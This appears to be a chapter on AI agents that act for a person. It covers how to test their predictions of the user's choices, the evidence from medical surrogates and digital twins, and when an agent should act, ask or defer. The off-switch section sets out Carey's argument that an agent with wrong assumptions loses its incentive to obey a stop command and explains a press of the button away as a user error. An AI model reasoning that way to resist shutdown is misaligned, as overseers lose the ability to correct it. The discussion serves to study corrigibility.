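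Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general assistant should aim to meet the standards of a good assistant instead of the user's preferences, and that everyone affected should have a say in those standards. They present this as a research programme and say that their arguments are brief. A good assistant would still need to know a lot about Nora's preferences, for example to book her a seat she likes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also accept that learning a reward function can suit narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values against one another. Most people are probably willing to do this when choosing a flight but not when making decisions about an old friendship.

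The alternatives they list include utilities that take a range of values instead of a single number. If Nora has decided only that an hour of her time is worth between $20 and $60, an agent can still pay $30 to save her two hours and refuse to pay $140, because both choices are right at every value in that range. Paying $90 would be worthwhile at some values in the range but not at others, and watching her book more flights won't necessarily settle the question, since she may not have decided.

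## Testing the agent's predictions against the person

Nobody can directly check an agent's estimate of what an hour of Nora's time is worth to her, but anyone can compare its predictions of her choices with what she chooses. A fair test needs Nora's own answers to questions the agent hasn't seen, a baseline that uses no information specific to her, and a measure of how consistently she answers.

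Suppose Nora answers 100 yes-or-no questions about invitations, trips and purchases without seeing what the agent predicted. The agent matches 72 of her answers. A copy of the same model with no information about her matches 68, since most people would refuse a five o'clock flight that saved them $10. Two weeks later Nora answers the questions again and gives the same answer to 80 of them, so her *test-retest accuracy* is 80 per cent. There are now several ways to report how well the agent did:

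- Its raw accuracy is 72 per cent.
- Its relative accuracy, which divides by Nora's test-retest accuracy, is 72/80 = 90 per cent.
- Its gain over the baseline, as a share of the gain available, is (72 − 68)/(80 − 68) = 33 per cent.

Only the last figure measures what the agent has learned about Nora. The copy with no information about her has a relative accuracy of 85 per cent. Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment used this kind of baseline.

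Test-retest accuracy is a practical ceiling, but an agent can sometimes exceed it. If Nora goes to six dinners in ten and cancels the rest more or less at random, her choices on two occasions match 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 per cent of the time. An agent that always predicts she will go is right 60 per cent of the time, though it has learned almost nothing about her.

### Relatives as delegates

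Long before software agents existed, doctors relied on people called *surrogates* to decide for patients who couldn't. If the patient hasn't named a surrogate, most American states direct doctors to a relative. The surrogate is supposed to use *substituted judgment*, which means making the decision the patient would have made. This is the first aim described for Toffler's OLIVER, to do what the user would do.

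Researchers test surrogates with imagined cases. In one, patients imagine that they have had a major stroke, have been in a coma for months and are unlikely to wake. They say whether they would want doctors to revive them if their heart stopped, and their surrogates separately predict the answer. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) pooled 16 studies of this kind, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 pairs of answers. The surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time.

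Surrogates whom the patient had chosen were no more accurate than the next of kin, and having discussed treatment beforehand didn't improve accuracy either. Individual studies differ on this. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review, lists a 1994 study in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate. The review's overall results are similar, though, with a median agreement of 71 per cent.

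In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), the same three researchers then asked how well someone could predict a patient's choices without knowing the patient. They used surveys of the American public to write a single rule. It predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1 per cent chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate, and will otherwise refuse it. Many of the scenarios gave no numbers, so the researchers relied on whether the patient's prospects were described positively or negatively.

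The rule was right in 78.5 per cent of cases, and surrogates were right in 78.4 per cent of the same scenarios. Both figures are above 68 per cent, probably because the scenarios that could be scored this way were easier and involved familiar conditions such as comas. On average, surrogates who knew the patient personally did no better than a one-sentence rule about Americans in general.

The rule and the surrogates can be equally accurate on average and still make different mistakes. The rule will be wrong about anyone who would want to stay alive in a permanent coma, while a husband or daughter might know this about the patient. If surrogates did get more of these patients right, they must have got more of the ordinary patients wrong for the averages to be equal.

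*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 per cent of patients changed their end-of-life preferences in unexpected ways, so some of the surrogates' errors may have been predictions that were right a year earlier. The 30 per cent figure doesn't limit predictive accuracy to 70 per cent, because a patient who changes one answer may keep all the others.

### A predictor trained on one patient

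Shalowitz and colleagues suggested refining their rule with facts about the patient, such as age, sex and education, and letting a computer look up what similar people want. Critics objected that even an accurate prediction would not respect the patient, because it would be based on other people's values.

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed an alternative called the P4, a language model with extra training on material from one person, such as emails, blog posts, medical records and questionnaire answers. It could also learn from games that make the person trade one thing against another. The P4 would predict which treatment the patient would want and how strongly. It would also estimate how much say they would want their family to have, since a patient might care more about who decides than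 about what is decided. Nobody had built a P4 at the time.

The proposal attracted more than fifteen published responses. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) sorted them into four groups in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. Critics doubted that the technology would work, worried about privacy and the use of social media posts, questioned whether the benefits would justify the cost, and feared damage to family relationships. On the technical side, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin pointed out that a model's answers can change with the politeness or word choice of the question, which makes it unclear which answer counts as the prediction. Earp and colleagues agree that this needs systematic testing, and add that the way a question is framed affects people too.

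Checking a P4 in real use would be very hard, because the patient can't be asked and may die as a result of the decision. Even a patient who recovers may have been changed by the illness, and so may judge the decision differently than they would have before. Earp and colleagues therefore propose the same kind of test that researchers used for surrogates, in which healthy people answer questions about imagined cases. They would also include people close to losing capacity, whose answers could be collected shortly before they lose it. This is a reasonable substitute, but it tests what people say about a situation they have not been in.

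Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the P4 fails whatever the patient's records contain. If they include clear statements about treatment, the family would do better to read those than a model's version of them, because training removes who the patient was talking to, when, and whether they were joking. If the records contain nothing relevant, the model relies on patterns from other people and still produces a plausible answer in the patient's style. Marchegiani instead proposes a search tool that would find and quote the patient's own statements, with their dates and sources, sorted by whether they support or oppose a treatment.

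The argument works well for explicit remarks, but less well for evidence that builds up over many choices. None of Nora's three flight bookings shows what an hour is worth to her, but together they supported an estimate. Marchegiani mostly excludes such evidence by requiring that it directly express the patient's beliefs or commitments. The other half of the argument is harder to answer, because a relative at the bedside cannot tell an informed prediction from an uninformed one. Comparing the predictions with a baseline would show how much the personal data helped across many patients, but not whether it helped with a particular patient.

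### Testing the medical predictors

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports a working predictor, built with machine-learning methods other than a language model trained on the patient's writing. It used data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether they would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One version used demographic facts, another used what a medical record would probably contain, and a third added richer information about the person's preferences. All three predicted better than the person's partner, and the best accuracy was 70.6 per cent. The team included Starke and Jox, who had earlier argued that the P4 was too optimistic.

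Language models have reached about the same figure. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng showed GPT-4 some of a patient's choices between two treatments and had it predict others. Its accuracy averaged 70.5 per cent. It scored 53 per cent with five sample choices, barely better than chance, and 64 per cent with ten. Adding more examples after that helped little.

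*Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, which appears to be an earlier report of the same work, describes 50 synthetic patients derived from real people's choices about cancer care. The treatments differed in expected survival, chance of long-term survival, limits on health and cost to the patient. In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues later wrote that results of about 70 per cent came from homogeneous preference data, and that it was still unclear whether models could predict individual differences. A model can do well without telling patients apart if they all want much the same thing.

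A small study shows why people should give their own answers before they see the prediction. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) had 15 people train a GPT-4o agent to make decisions about resuscitation for them. Participants listed what they valued in daily life and in medical care, and rated how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then considered five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness. In each one, they recorded their own choice before reading the agent's recommendation and reasons, then said whether they agreed.

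They agreed in 65 of 75 cases, or 87 per cent. But in nine of those 65, the agent had recommended the opposite of what the person had just chosen, so it matched their original answers in 56 cases, or 75 per cent. Always guessing the group's more common answer to each scenario would have matched 53, based on the individual decisions that Sim and colleagues list. Guessing this way requires knowing the group's answers in advance, but the result shows how little room the agent had to demonstrate personal knowledge.

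The nine reversals could mean that the agent's reasons helped people see what they really wanted, which would be a success if the agent's aim is to choose what its user would endorse on reflection. But the agent may also have talked them into agreeing, with a fluent explanation built from their own stated values. The 87 per cent figure doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, and neither would a satisfaction survey of a personal delegate's users. Asking people about those nine decisions again a month later, without showing them the agent's reasons, would have helped.

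### Digital twins and their baselines

*Patient preference predictors revisited* describes a "race for Px", in which each new predictor uses more personal data than the last. The assumption is that more detailed data will better predict what the patient wants. Researchers have tested this assumption on a larger scale with digital twins, which are language models that answer questions as a particular person would.

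The early results looked very good. Park and colleagues interviewed more than 1,000 people for two hours each and built a twin from each transcript. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the twins reached a relative accuracy of 85 per cent, meaning that they matched people's answers 85 per cent as well as people matched their own earlier answers. Another team built Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions. Twins built from it matched 72 per cent of the answers the team had held back, for a relative accuracy of 88 per cent, which implies that people matched about 82 per cent of their own earlier answers.

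*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) points out weaknesses in these tests. The Twin-2K-500 team did not compare its twins with models that knew only a person's demographics. Both teams also used well-known surveys and experiments, whose results may have been in the models' training data.

Peng and colleagues invited people from the Twin-2K-500 sample to take part in 19 new studies, and 1,784 did. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as how willing people were to share a news article or apply for a job. Each person's twin, a copy of GPT-4.1 given all of that person's earlier answers (about 128,000 characters of text), answered the same new questions.

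They scored each answer by its distance from the person's own, as a share of the length of the scale:

accuracy = 1 − (average distance between the two answers) / (range of the scale)

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6 = 0.83. The researchers also measured the correlation across people for each question, which shows whether people who gave higher answers tended to have twins that did too. The correlation is 1 if the twins' answers rise and fall exactly in line with the people's, and about 0 if there is no relationship.

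| What the model had | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, with no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The twins beat random answers by 0.119, but a model given no information about the person still beat random answers by 0.105. Using the full profile instead of just 14 demographic facts improved the score by 0.002, which was not statistically significant.

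Random answers score as high as 0.629 because a guess on a scale is usually not very far off. If someone answers 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, a random guess misses by 12/7, or about 1.7 points, on average, which gives an accuracy of 0.71. A model with data on which answers are common can score considerably higher without any information about the individual.

The correlations are more favourable to the twins, since the full profile did clearly better than demographics alone. But a correlation of 0.20 means the twins' answers accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation between people on a typical question.

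Peng and colleagues give an example of how personal data can improve the correlation without improving the accuracy. Two people with the same demographics answer 2 and 4 when asked to rate how little control they feel they have. Demographic twins answer 3 for both, so each is wrong by one point. Full twins answer 3 and 5, so each is still wrong by one point, but the two people are in the right order. The right order may be enough for a company deciding which customers to contact first, but it is much less useful to someone whose agent has to answer for them.

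If the full twins' answers were always one point too high, a developer could subtract that point. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tried such corrections on personality questions, using some people's real answers to measure how far off the twins were. Correcting each question separately removed most of the error in the average scores, but it had little effect on how well the twins' answers distinguished one person from another.

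Twins get higher correlations when the correlation is calculated across questions for each person, as Park and colleagues did, instead of across people for each question. Nearly everyone rates being healthy above owning a luxury watch, so a twin that predicts only this will get a high correlation across questions for almost anybody. In Zhang and Ma's tests, correlations across questions were medium to large, while most correlations across people were below 0.30.

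### Five ways the twins were wrong

Peng and colleagues describe five distortions in the twins' answers. One, *insufficient individuation*, is that the twins were too much alike. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The full twins' answers were also closer to those of the model that knew nothing about the person (an average of 0.175 away on a scale from 0 to 1) than to those of the people they were supposed to represent (0.252 away).

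*Stereotyping* affected the differences that remained. The full twins were closest to the twins built from demographics, at a distance of 0.132. So the model seems to have relied heavily on facts such as age, income and political party, even though it had a person's answers to more than 500 questions. Rich's Grundy used stereotypes openly in 1979, and readers could tell it when it was wrong about them.

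The researchers call differences in accuracy between groups *representation bias*. Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. A company that tested a delegate mainly on its own staff might therefore overestimate how well it would serve everyone else.

The twins' answers also leaned in particular directions, which Peng and colleagues call *ideological bias*. Compared with the answers of the people they represented, they showed more trust in others and more acceptance of hiring by algorithm, and were less likely to describe targeted advertising as an intrusion on privacy. The last error is worrying in a personal agent, which might have to decide what to reveal about its user.

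Finally, the twins were *hyper-rational*. They tended to answer questions with a correct answer perfectly, and they often made the textbook choice where people didn't. An agent can know more than its user, but it has to recognise what the user doesn't know. In one new experiment, the twins didn't show people's usual tendency to stick with a default option, but they showed it strongly in a classic version, probably because it was described in their training data. This is a good reason to test an agent on new questions.

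Newer or different models did not solve these problems. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 with extra training on the dataset. The original GPT-4.1, with its randomness turned off, gave the highest average correlation, 0.232. Replacing the full profile with a summary a tenth as long made little difference, so the profile's length does not seem to have limited the twins.

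Zhang and Ma found a similar pattern in other models. Average accuracy on 17 tasks from Twin-2K-500 ranged from 67.8 to 72.0 per cent, which was no real improvement on the original 72 per cent. On about half of the tasks, correlations across people were no better than random answers might produce. In a question about vaccination, about 45 per cent of people refused the vaccine, compared with at most 9.4 per cent of the twins in the five models for which Zhang and Ma give a figure. There was progress in reproducing the biases people showed in 16 experiments. Most models reproduced between five and seven, but DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced eleven. None of these models is among the strongest available at the end of 2026, so a stronger one might do better.

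Zhang and Ma had digital twins predict answers to a personality questionnaire. Twins given only the information most closely related to personality did nearly as well as twins given everything, and occasionally better. Both did better than twins given only demographics. This suggests that an agent that decides about dinners should learn about its user's dinners, and that thousands of facts about other subjects may add little.

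### Predicting a vote

Toffler thought an OLIVER could predict whether its owner would vote for candidate X. An agent could score well on this test by knowing only its user's party. If 90 per cent of a party's members vote for its candidate, an agent that predicts every member will do so is right 90 per cent of the time. Knowing more about the user can improve predictions only for the other 10 per cent, who are the members for whom a personal delegate would be worth having.

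In the Columbia studies, the twins' correlations with their human counterparts were lower on political outcomes than on others, even though each twin had been given its person's party and ideology. The correlations were also lower on questions where one answer would make a person look good. The twins were less accurate for people with strong political views than for moderates.

Shared errors matter more in politics than in shopping. Among other biases, Peng and colleagues found that twins were more willing than the people they modelled to pay taxes to improve healthcare for everyone. Suppose 48 per cent of voters support such a tax, so it would fail, and everyone lets an agent vote for them. The agents get every supporter right but mistake one opponent in ten for a supporter. The tax then passes with 48 + 0.1 × 52 = 53.2 per cent of the vote, though the agents were right about 94.8 per cent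 of voters.

If the agents had instead been wrong about one voter in twenty on each side, their accuracy would have been about the same. Support would have been 0.95 × 48 + 0.05 × 52 = 48.2 per cent, and the tax would have failed, as it should have. Errors that all lean one way add up across a population instead of largely cancelling out as these do. A user could be quite satisfied with an agent that was right about them 95 per cent of the time and never notice this problem, because it exists only at the level of the electorate. Toffler's committee of OLIVERs would have the same problem if they all ran on the same model.

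### Mistakes that an average hides

Average accuracy counts every mistake equally. A study of stroke treatment, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, shows what this can conceal. In one scenario, 200 patients said whether they would want tPA, a drug that dissolves blood clots, and their surrogates predicted the answers:

| | Patient wants the drug | Patient refuses it |
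|---|---|---|
| Surrogate predicts yes | 191 | 4 |
| Surrogate predicts no | 4 | 1 |

The surrogates were right 192 times, or 96 per cent. But only five patients would have refused the drug, and the surrogates identified one of them. Someone who said yes for every patient would have been right 195 times, or 97.5 per cent, but would have identified none of the five who would have refused.

Statisticians correct for this with a measure called *kappa*, which compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

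kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

Patients and surrogates each said yes 97.5 per cent of the time, so even unrelated answers would agree in 0.975 × 0.975 + 0.025 × 0.025 = 95.1 per cent of cases. The observed agreement was 96.0 per cent, which gives a kappa of (0.960 − 0.951)/(1 − 0.951) = 0.18, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. This was the best of the study's four scenarios, and the worst had a kappa of −0.02.

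Which method is better depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let withholding the drug from a patient who wants it count as 1, and giving it to a patient who refuses it count as w. The surrogates' mistakes then add up to 4 + 4w, and the mistakes from always saying yes add up to 5w. If the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, w is 1 and the totals are 8 and 5, so always saying yes is better. If w is 10, the totals are 44 and 50, so the surrogates do better despite their lower accuracy. The totals are equal when w is 4. Measuring accuracy doesn't determine w, and patients may disagree about it.

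A personal delegate makes many more decisions than a surrogate, and most of them are trivial. Suppose Nora's agent gets 5 per cent of routine decisions wrong and each error costs $5, an average of about 25 cents per decision. One decision in 300 is a major one, such as signing a lease, and the agent always gets these wrong, at $6,000 each. Averaged over all decisions, the major errors cost $20 per decision. They lower the agent's accuracy by about a third of a percentage point but account for nearly 99 per cent of the cost.

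Testing the agent on a random sample of 100 decisions would probably not reveal the problem, because the chance that the sample contains no decision of the expensive kind is (299/300)^100, or about 72 per cent. Whoever tests the agent has to include such decisions deliberately and report the results for them separately.

An agent can also predict every answer correctly without having learned the person's reasons. Three of Sim and colleagues' 15 participants refused resuscitation in all five scenarios. A program that always predicted refusal would have been right about these three every time, without any information about what they cared about. Different values can produce identical choices, as the theorem about hidden values showed.

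Two hypothetical patients both give five more years of life a value of 5. One counts the pain of treatment as 8 and the burden on her family as 0, while the other counts them as 2 and 6. Resuscitation is worth 5 − 8 − 0 = −3 to the first and 5 − 2 − 6 = −3 to the second, so both refuse it, and an agent that mixed up their reasons would still predict both refusals.

Then a new public programme starts to pay for nursing care at home, and the burden on the family disappears. Resuscitation is still worth −3 to the patient who fears pain, but it is now worth 5 − 2 = 3 to the one who was worried about her family. An agent that had attributed her refusals to fear of pain would keep refusing for her. To find this mistake in advance, someone would have to ask her what she would want if her family did not have to look after her, and check whether the agent predicted that her answer would change.

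## Deciding when the agent may act and when it must ask

An agent that gets small decisions right and a few big ones badly wrong could still be useful if it handed the big ones back to its user. Nora first has to decide which kinds of decisions her agent may make. She might let it book flights, for example, but not answer old friends. Within the kinds she allows, the agent has to judge when to act and when to ask her.

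### Which decisions people hand over

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. Each person rated nine of 45 tasks, one drawn at random from each of nine areas of life. The main question was how much of each task they would want an AI system to do, from none (0) to all (4), if it could do the whole task.

Of the 2,601 answers, 15 per cent were for handing over the entire task, 16 per cent were for handing over none of it, and the rest fell in between. Travel had the highest average, at 2.40, just ahead of communication at 2.37. Work, physical health and creative tasks averaged just under 2, and mental health was lowest at 1.51. Personal finance averaged 2.07, but 17 per cent of its answers were for handing over everything and 19 per cent for handing over nothing, so no single default setting would suit both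 groups.

People who trusted the AI more wanted to delegate more to it, by about half a point for each extra point of trust on a five-point scale. People also wanted to delegate more if they had used AI for the same task before or expected to save money, and slightly less if they worried that life would become less fulfilling. Concern about privacy made no difference once the analysis controlled for the other factors. These are correlations, so some people may trust an agent with a task because they want to be rid of it.

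Wheeler and colleagues also asked people who wanted at least some automation how the AI should do the task. In 48 per cent of the usable answers, people wanted it to carry out the task or produce the result itself. In 66 per cent they wanted it to help or work alongside them, and 26 per cent asked for both. One person wanted an agent to find times for an appointment but to "ask for my approval before confirming". Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want the agent to do much of the work while they keep the final say. Their count supports this only modestly, since 8.8 per cent of the answers explicitly mentioned review, approval or a final decision. But the question didn't ask about approval, so people who didn't mention it may still have wanted it.

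In the sample, 62 per cent held a positive view of AI, and the tasks were hypothetical. The categories are also too broad to use as settings. For appointment scheduling, 77 per cent of answers asked the AI to do the whole job, while 92 per cent of those about support in emotional distress asked for help or collaboration. But a reply to Zoe's invitation both schedules an appointment and says farewell to a friend, and Nora might delegate one and not the other.

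### Choices that matter because of who makes them

Some people would want to make certain decisions themselves even if their agent never made a mistake. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued in *The Significance of Choice* (1988) that choosing can have value beyond its result. Someone may want to choose their partner's present themselves, even if a friend with better taste would choose a nicer one, because the present is supposed to express what they feel. Toffler's OLIVER could order perfect flowers for its owner's wife and still spoil the gift, because the owner didn't choose them.

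A defender of delegation can reply that handing over a choice is also a choice. Wu and colleagues count the ability to choose which decisions to delegate as part of human agency, along with setting goals and changing course. Nora may care about choosing her friends' presents but not her flights, and an agent that books the flights leaves her more time for the presents. Insisting that she make every decision herself would override her wish to delegate some of them.

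The reply is convincing for decisions that Nora knowingly hands over and can take back. It doesn't cover an agent that was put in charge of her flights and gradually starts answering her friends because its predictions about them have become good. It also leaves out Zoe, who might be hurt to learn that software wrote Nora's warm acceptance, even if Nora had allowed it.

The survey suggests that this matters to people for everyday tasks, but not a great deal. The worry about fulfilment had a small effect, and how closely a task's results touched on someone's identity had no separate effect. But we can learn little from an average over recipes, translation and travel about the few decisions a particular person wants to keep. Nora needs a way to reserve those decisions outright, because no level of accuracy would justify taking them from her.

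### Two thresholds

For decisions the user has handed over, the simplest rule is that the agent acts when it is sure enough. Pattie Maes described a version for handling mail in *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload* (1994). Her agents stored past situations and what the user had done in each. When a new message arrived, the agent found the most similar past cases, predicted an action from them and gave the prediction a confidence level. Confidence was higher when the past cases closely resembled the new one and the user had taken the same action in them.

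The user set two thresholds for each kind of action:

- Above the "do-it" threshold, the agent acted and added the action to a report that the user could read later.
- Between the "tell-me" threshold and the "do-it" threshold, it made a suggestion and waited for the user to confirm.
- Below the "tell-me" threshold, it left the matter to the user.

Someone who never wanted the agent to delete mail by itself could set the "do-it" threshold for deletion to the maximum. Users could also start with high thresholds and lower them as they saw the agent get things right and came to trust it.

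However, the confidence level combines different kinds of evidence. Azhar (2026), in *Your agent, whose interests?*, quotes Maes's statement that an agent learns "from the user as well as from agents assisting other users". Learning from other users' agents helps in an agent's first week, but a confidence of 0.9 is compared with the same threshold whether it comes from strangers' habits or Nora's. Nora also has to choose one threshold for "booking flights", though some wrong bookings would cost her $40 and others $400.

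### What a question is worth

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research proposed a rule that accounts for the stakes in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His program LookOut read a user's incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It then compared the expected utility of three options: doing nothing, asking the user, or acting on the calendar without asking. Unwanted actions and needless questions both lowered the expected utility. LookOut also learned roughly how long people spent reading a message, so it could wait to offer help until they had probably finished.

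The same comparison works for Nora's flights. After two fast bookings, her agent gives a probability of 0.88 to an hour being worth $60 to her and 0.12 to its being worth $20. It can now book another flight that costs $100 more and saves three hours. If an hour is worth $60, she gains $80, and if it is worth $20, she loses $40. Using the unrounded probabilities, 0.878 and 0.122:

- Booking without asking is worth 0.878 × 80 − 0.122 × 40 = $65.40 on average.
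- Asking first is worth 0.878 × 80 = $70.20, because the agent books only if she wants the flight.

The question is therefore worth about $4.90, the chance of a mistake multiplied by its cost. If the fare had conditions that made an unwanted booking cost her $400, the question would be worth about $49, even though the agent would be just as confident.

In general, let p be the probability that the user wants the action, G the gain if they do and L the loss if they don't. Without asking, the agent can act, which is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average, or do nothing, which is worth zero. Asking is worth pG. The improvement over the better of the other two options is:

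value of asking = the smaller of (1 − p)L and pG

The agent should ask when this is more than c, the cost of the question. That cost includes the disruption to Nora, who may lose far more than the ten seconds it takes to answer if she is interrupted in the middle of her grant application. If c is $6, the agent should book the first flight without asking and ask about the second.

Maes's thresholds come out of the same calculation. Acting beats asking when (1 − p)L is less than c, so the "do-it" threshold is 1 − c/L. Asking beats doing nothing when pG is more than c, so the "tell-me" threshold is c/G, or 0.075 for these flights. With p at 0.88 and c at $6:

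| Loss if she doesn't want it | Value of asking | "Do-it" threshold | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $1.20 | 0.40 | Book |
| $40 | $4.90 | 0.85 | Book |
| $400 | $49 | 0.985 | Ask |
| $4,000 | $70.20 | 0.9985 | Ask |

A fixed "do-it" threshold of 0.9 would be too strict for the $40 mistake and much too loose for the $400 one. The value of asking stops rising once the possible loss passes about $576, because an agent that couldn't ask would then leave the flight alone, and the most it could lose is the missed gain.

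An agent can sometimes avoid asking by choosing an action that the user can easily undo. If Nora can cancel the fast flight without charge and cancelling takes about $3 worth of effort, a mistaken booking costs her $3, and asking first is worth 37 cents. The agent should book the seat and tell her afterwards. This works only if she reads the message before the cancellation period ends, and she may not if she is busy finishing a grant application.

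### An agent that is too sure

All of this depends on p, and an agent with the wrong p will misjudge how much asking is worth. For example, after ten of the fast flights that Nora's employer paid for, an agent that doesn't know who paid puts the probability of $20 at about 0.00005. If it then considers a flight that Nora will pay for herself, with a possible loss of $400, it calculates that asking her is worth two cents, so it books without asking.

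Since someone else was paying, the probability should have stayed near 0.5. At that probability, booking without asking loses an average of 0.5 × 400 − 0.5 × 80 = $160, and asking gains an average of $40. The agent valued the question at two cents and booked without asking, but asking would have been worth $200 more on average.

The expected-utility rule makes this kind of error hard to notice. An underconfident agent asks too often and is corrected by the answers, while an overconfident agent skips the questions that would reveal its mistake. Nora may see the charge on her card and object, but she has no similar way to notice many other mistakes, such as when the agent declines an invitation to a party she would have enjoyed.

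One way round this is to ask a few questions that the calculation doesn't justify. The agent could pick one booking in twenty at random, write down its prediction, and ask Nora before acting. If she disagrees with one in ten of the predictions it rated 99 per cent likely, its probabilities are too extreme and it should ask more often overall. Rare, expensive decisions would seldom appear in such a sample, so it makes more sense to ask about those every time.

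### Letting the person stop the agent

A user who hasn't answered a question may still be able to press an off switch. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to disable that switch, since it can't achieve the goal while switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2017) showed that a machine can have a reason to leave the switch alone if it is unsure what the person wants.

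The robot in the game has three options. It can take an action straight away, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait while the person decides whether to allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth U to the person, who knows U. The robot has only probabilities for it, and being off is worth zero. On average, the options are worth:

- acting: E[U]
- switching off: 0
- waiting: E[max(U, 0)]

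E[ ] means the average over everything the robot thinks possible. If the person always judges correctly, they allow the action when U is positive and stop it when U is negative. Waiting is then at least as good as either alternative whatever U turns out to be, and better on average if the robot thinks U could be positive or negative. For Nora's $40 flight, waiting gains $4.90, the same as asking a free question would, because allowing or stopping the booking gives the agent the same information as answering yes or no.

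The gain from waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. Suppose it expects an action to be worth $10 to the person, with the possible values forming a bell curve around that figure. If the standard deviation is $20, waiting gains an average of $3.96. If the standard deviation is $5, harmful values are rare and waiting gains an average of only 4 cents. A robot that is completely certain gains nothing from the switch.

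The gain from waiting also shrinks as the person makes more mistakes. If Nora gives the wrong answer with probability e, she sometimes stops bookings she would have liked and allows ones she wouldn't. Waiting then gains (1 − p)(1 − e)L − peG over booking without her. For the $40 flight, this reaches zero when e is about 6.5 per cent, so an agent that thinks she errs more often than that does better, by its own estimate, to book without her. For the $400 flight, the threshold is 41 per cent. An agent reasoning this way therefore accepts a higher error rate from the user when a mistake would cost more.

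Some people will find that unsettling, and they have more reason to if the agent's starting assumptions are wrong. Ryan Carey argued in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that a mistake in the prior or in the set of possible rewards can remove the agent's incentive to obey a shutdown command. Suppose the designer of Nora's agent allowed only two values for her time, $60 and $80 an hour, when the true value is $20. The fast flight looks good at both values, worth $80 or $140, so the agent gains nothing by waiting. If it also believes that Nora sometimes presses the wrong button, it expects waiting to turn out worse than acting at once. And if she does press stop, the agent can explain it only as a slip, because the flight is a good idea at every value it considers.

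A designer could give the agent a broader prior that assigns some probability to values nobody expected. That helps, but the designer still has to think of the possibilities, and a person's behaviour can't fully reveal which ones are missing. The safety argument is therefore weakest when the agent has badly misread its user, which is when the user most needs the off switch. Carey concluded that obedience to a stop command should depend on weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small component that people can verify, rather than on the whole prior being right.

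### Approval rules in current products

Commercial agents mostly decide when to ask by the kind of action, usually asking before they send messages or spend money. Muse checks with its user before it sends an email or makes a purchase, according to Fast Company Middle East. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reports that Meta requires a separate approval for each purchase, even from a connected shop with a saved payment method. Purchases through OpenAI's Wallet feature also need the user's approval, according to Ortiz's *Dots opens up* (2026). Of the other two agents that Wu and colleagues compare, Grok Bot returns to the user when it needs approval, and Cue is meant to have its own email, phone and wallet, within boundaries that the user sets.

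OpenAI gives its reasons for asking in a help page on the apps that users connect to ChatGPT, such as email. An action may need more review if it can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be difficult to undo, according to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*. Depending on the account and the app, a user may see four settings:

- *Always ask* requires approval even for reading information.
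- *Allow read actions* lets ChatGPT read freely but requires approval for changes.
- *Allow low-risk actions* also lets it make minor changes, while riskier ones may need confirmation or be refused.
- *Allow all actions* removes the extra prompts. The standard account-wide menu doesn't offer it, though individual apps may.

These criteria are a rough guide to L, the loss from a mistake, since a sent email is hard to take back and a purchase costs money. But they leave out p, the chance of a mistake, so a user who has bought the same razor blades every month for ten years gets the same prompt as one buying a sofa. If a wrong packet of blades costs $5 and the agent errs one time in twenty, asking saves 25 cents on average, and the user may well prefer losing that to being interrupted.

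Letting users set amounts would bring the rules closer to the calculation. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reports that when the two companies announced a payments deal in June, they planned to let users set spending caps, restrict which merchants an agent can pay and choose when it needs approval. A cap limits how much money a single mistake can cost, and Nora can choose one without knowing anything about probabilities. But it wouldn't prevent an unfriendly reply to Zoe, because sending one costs no money.

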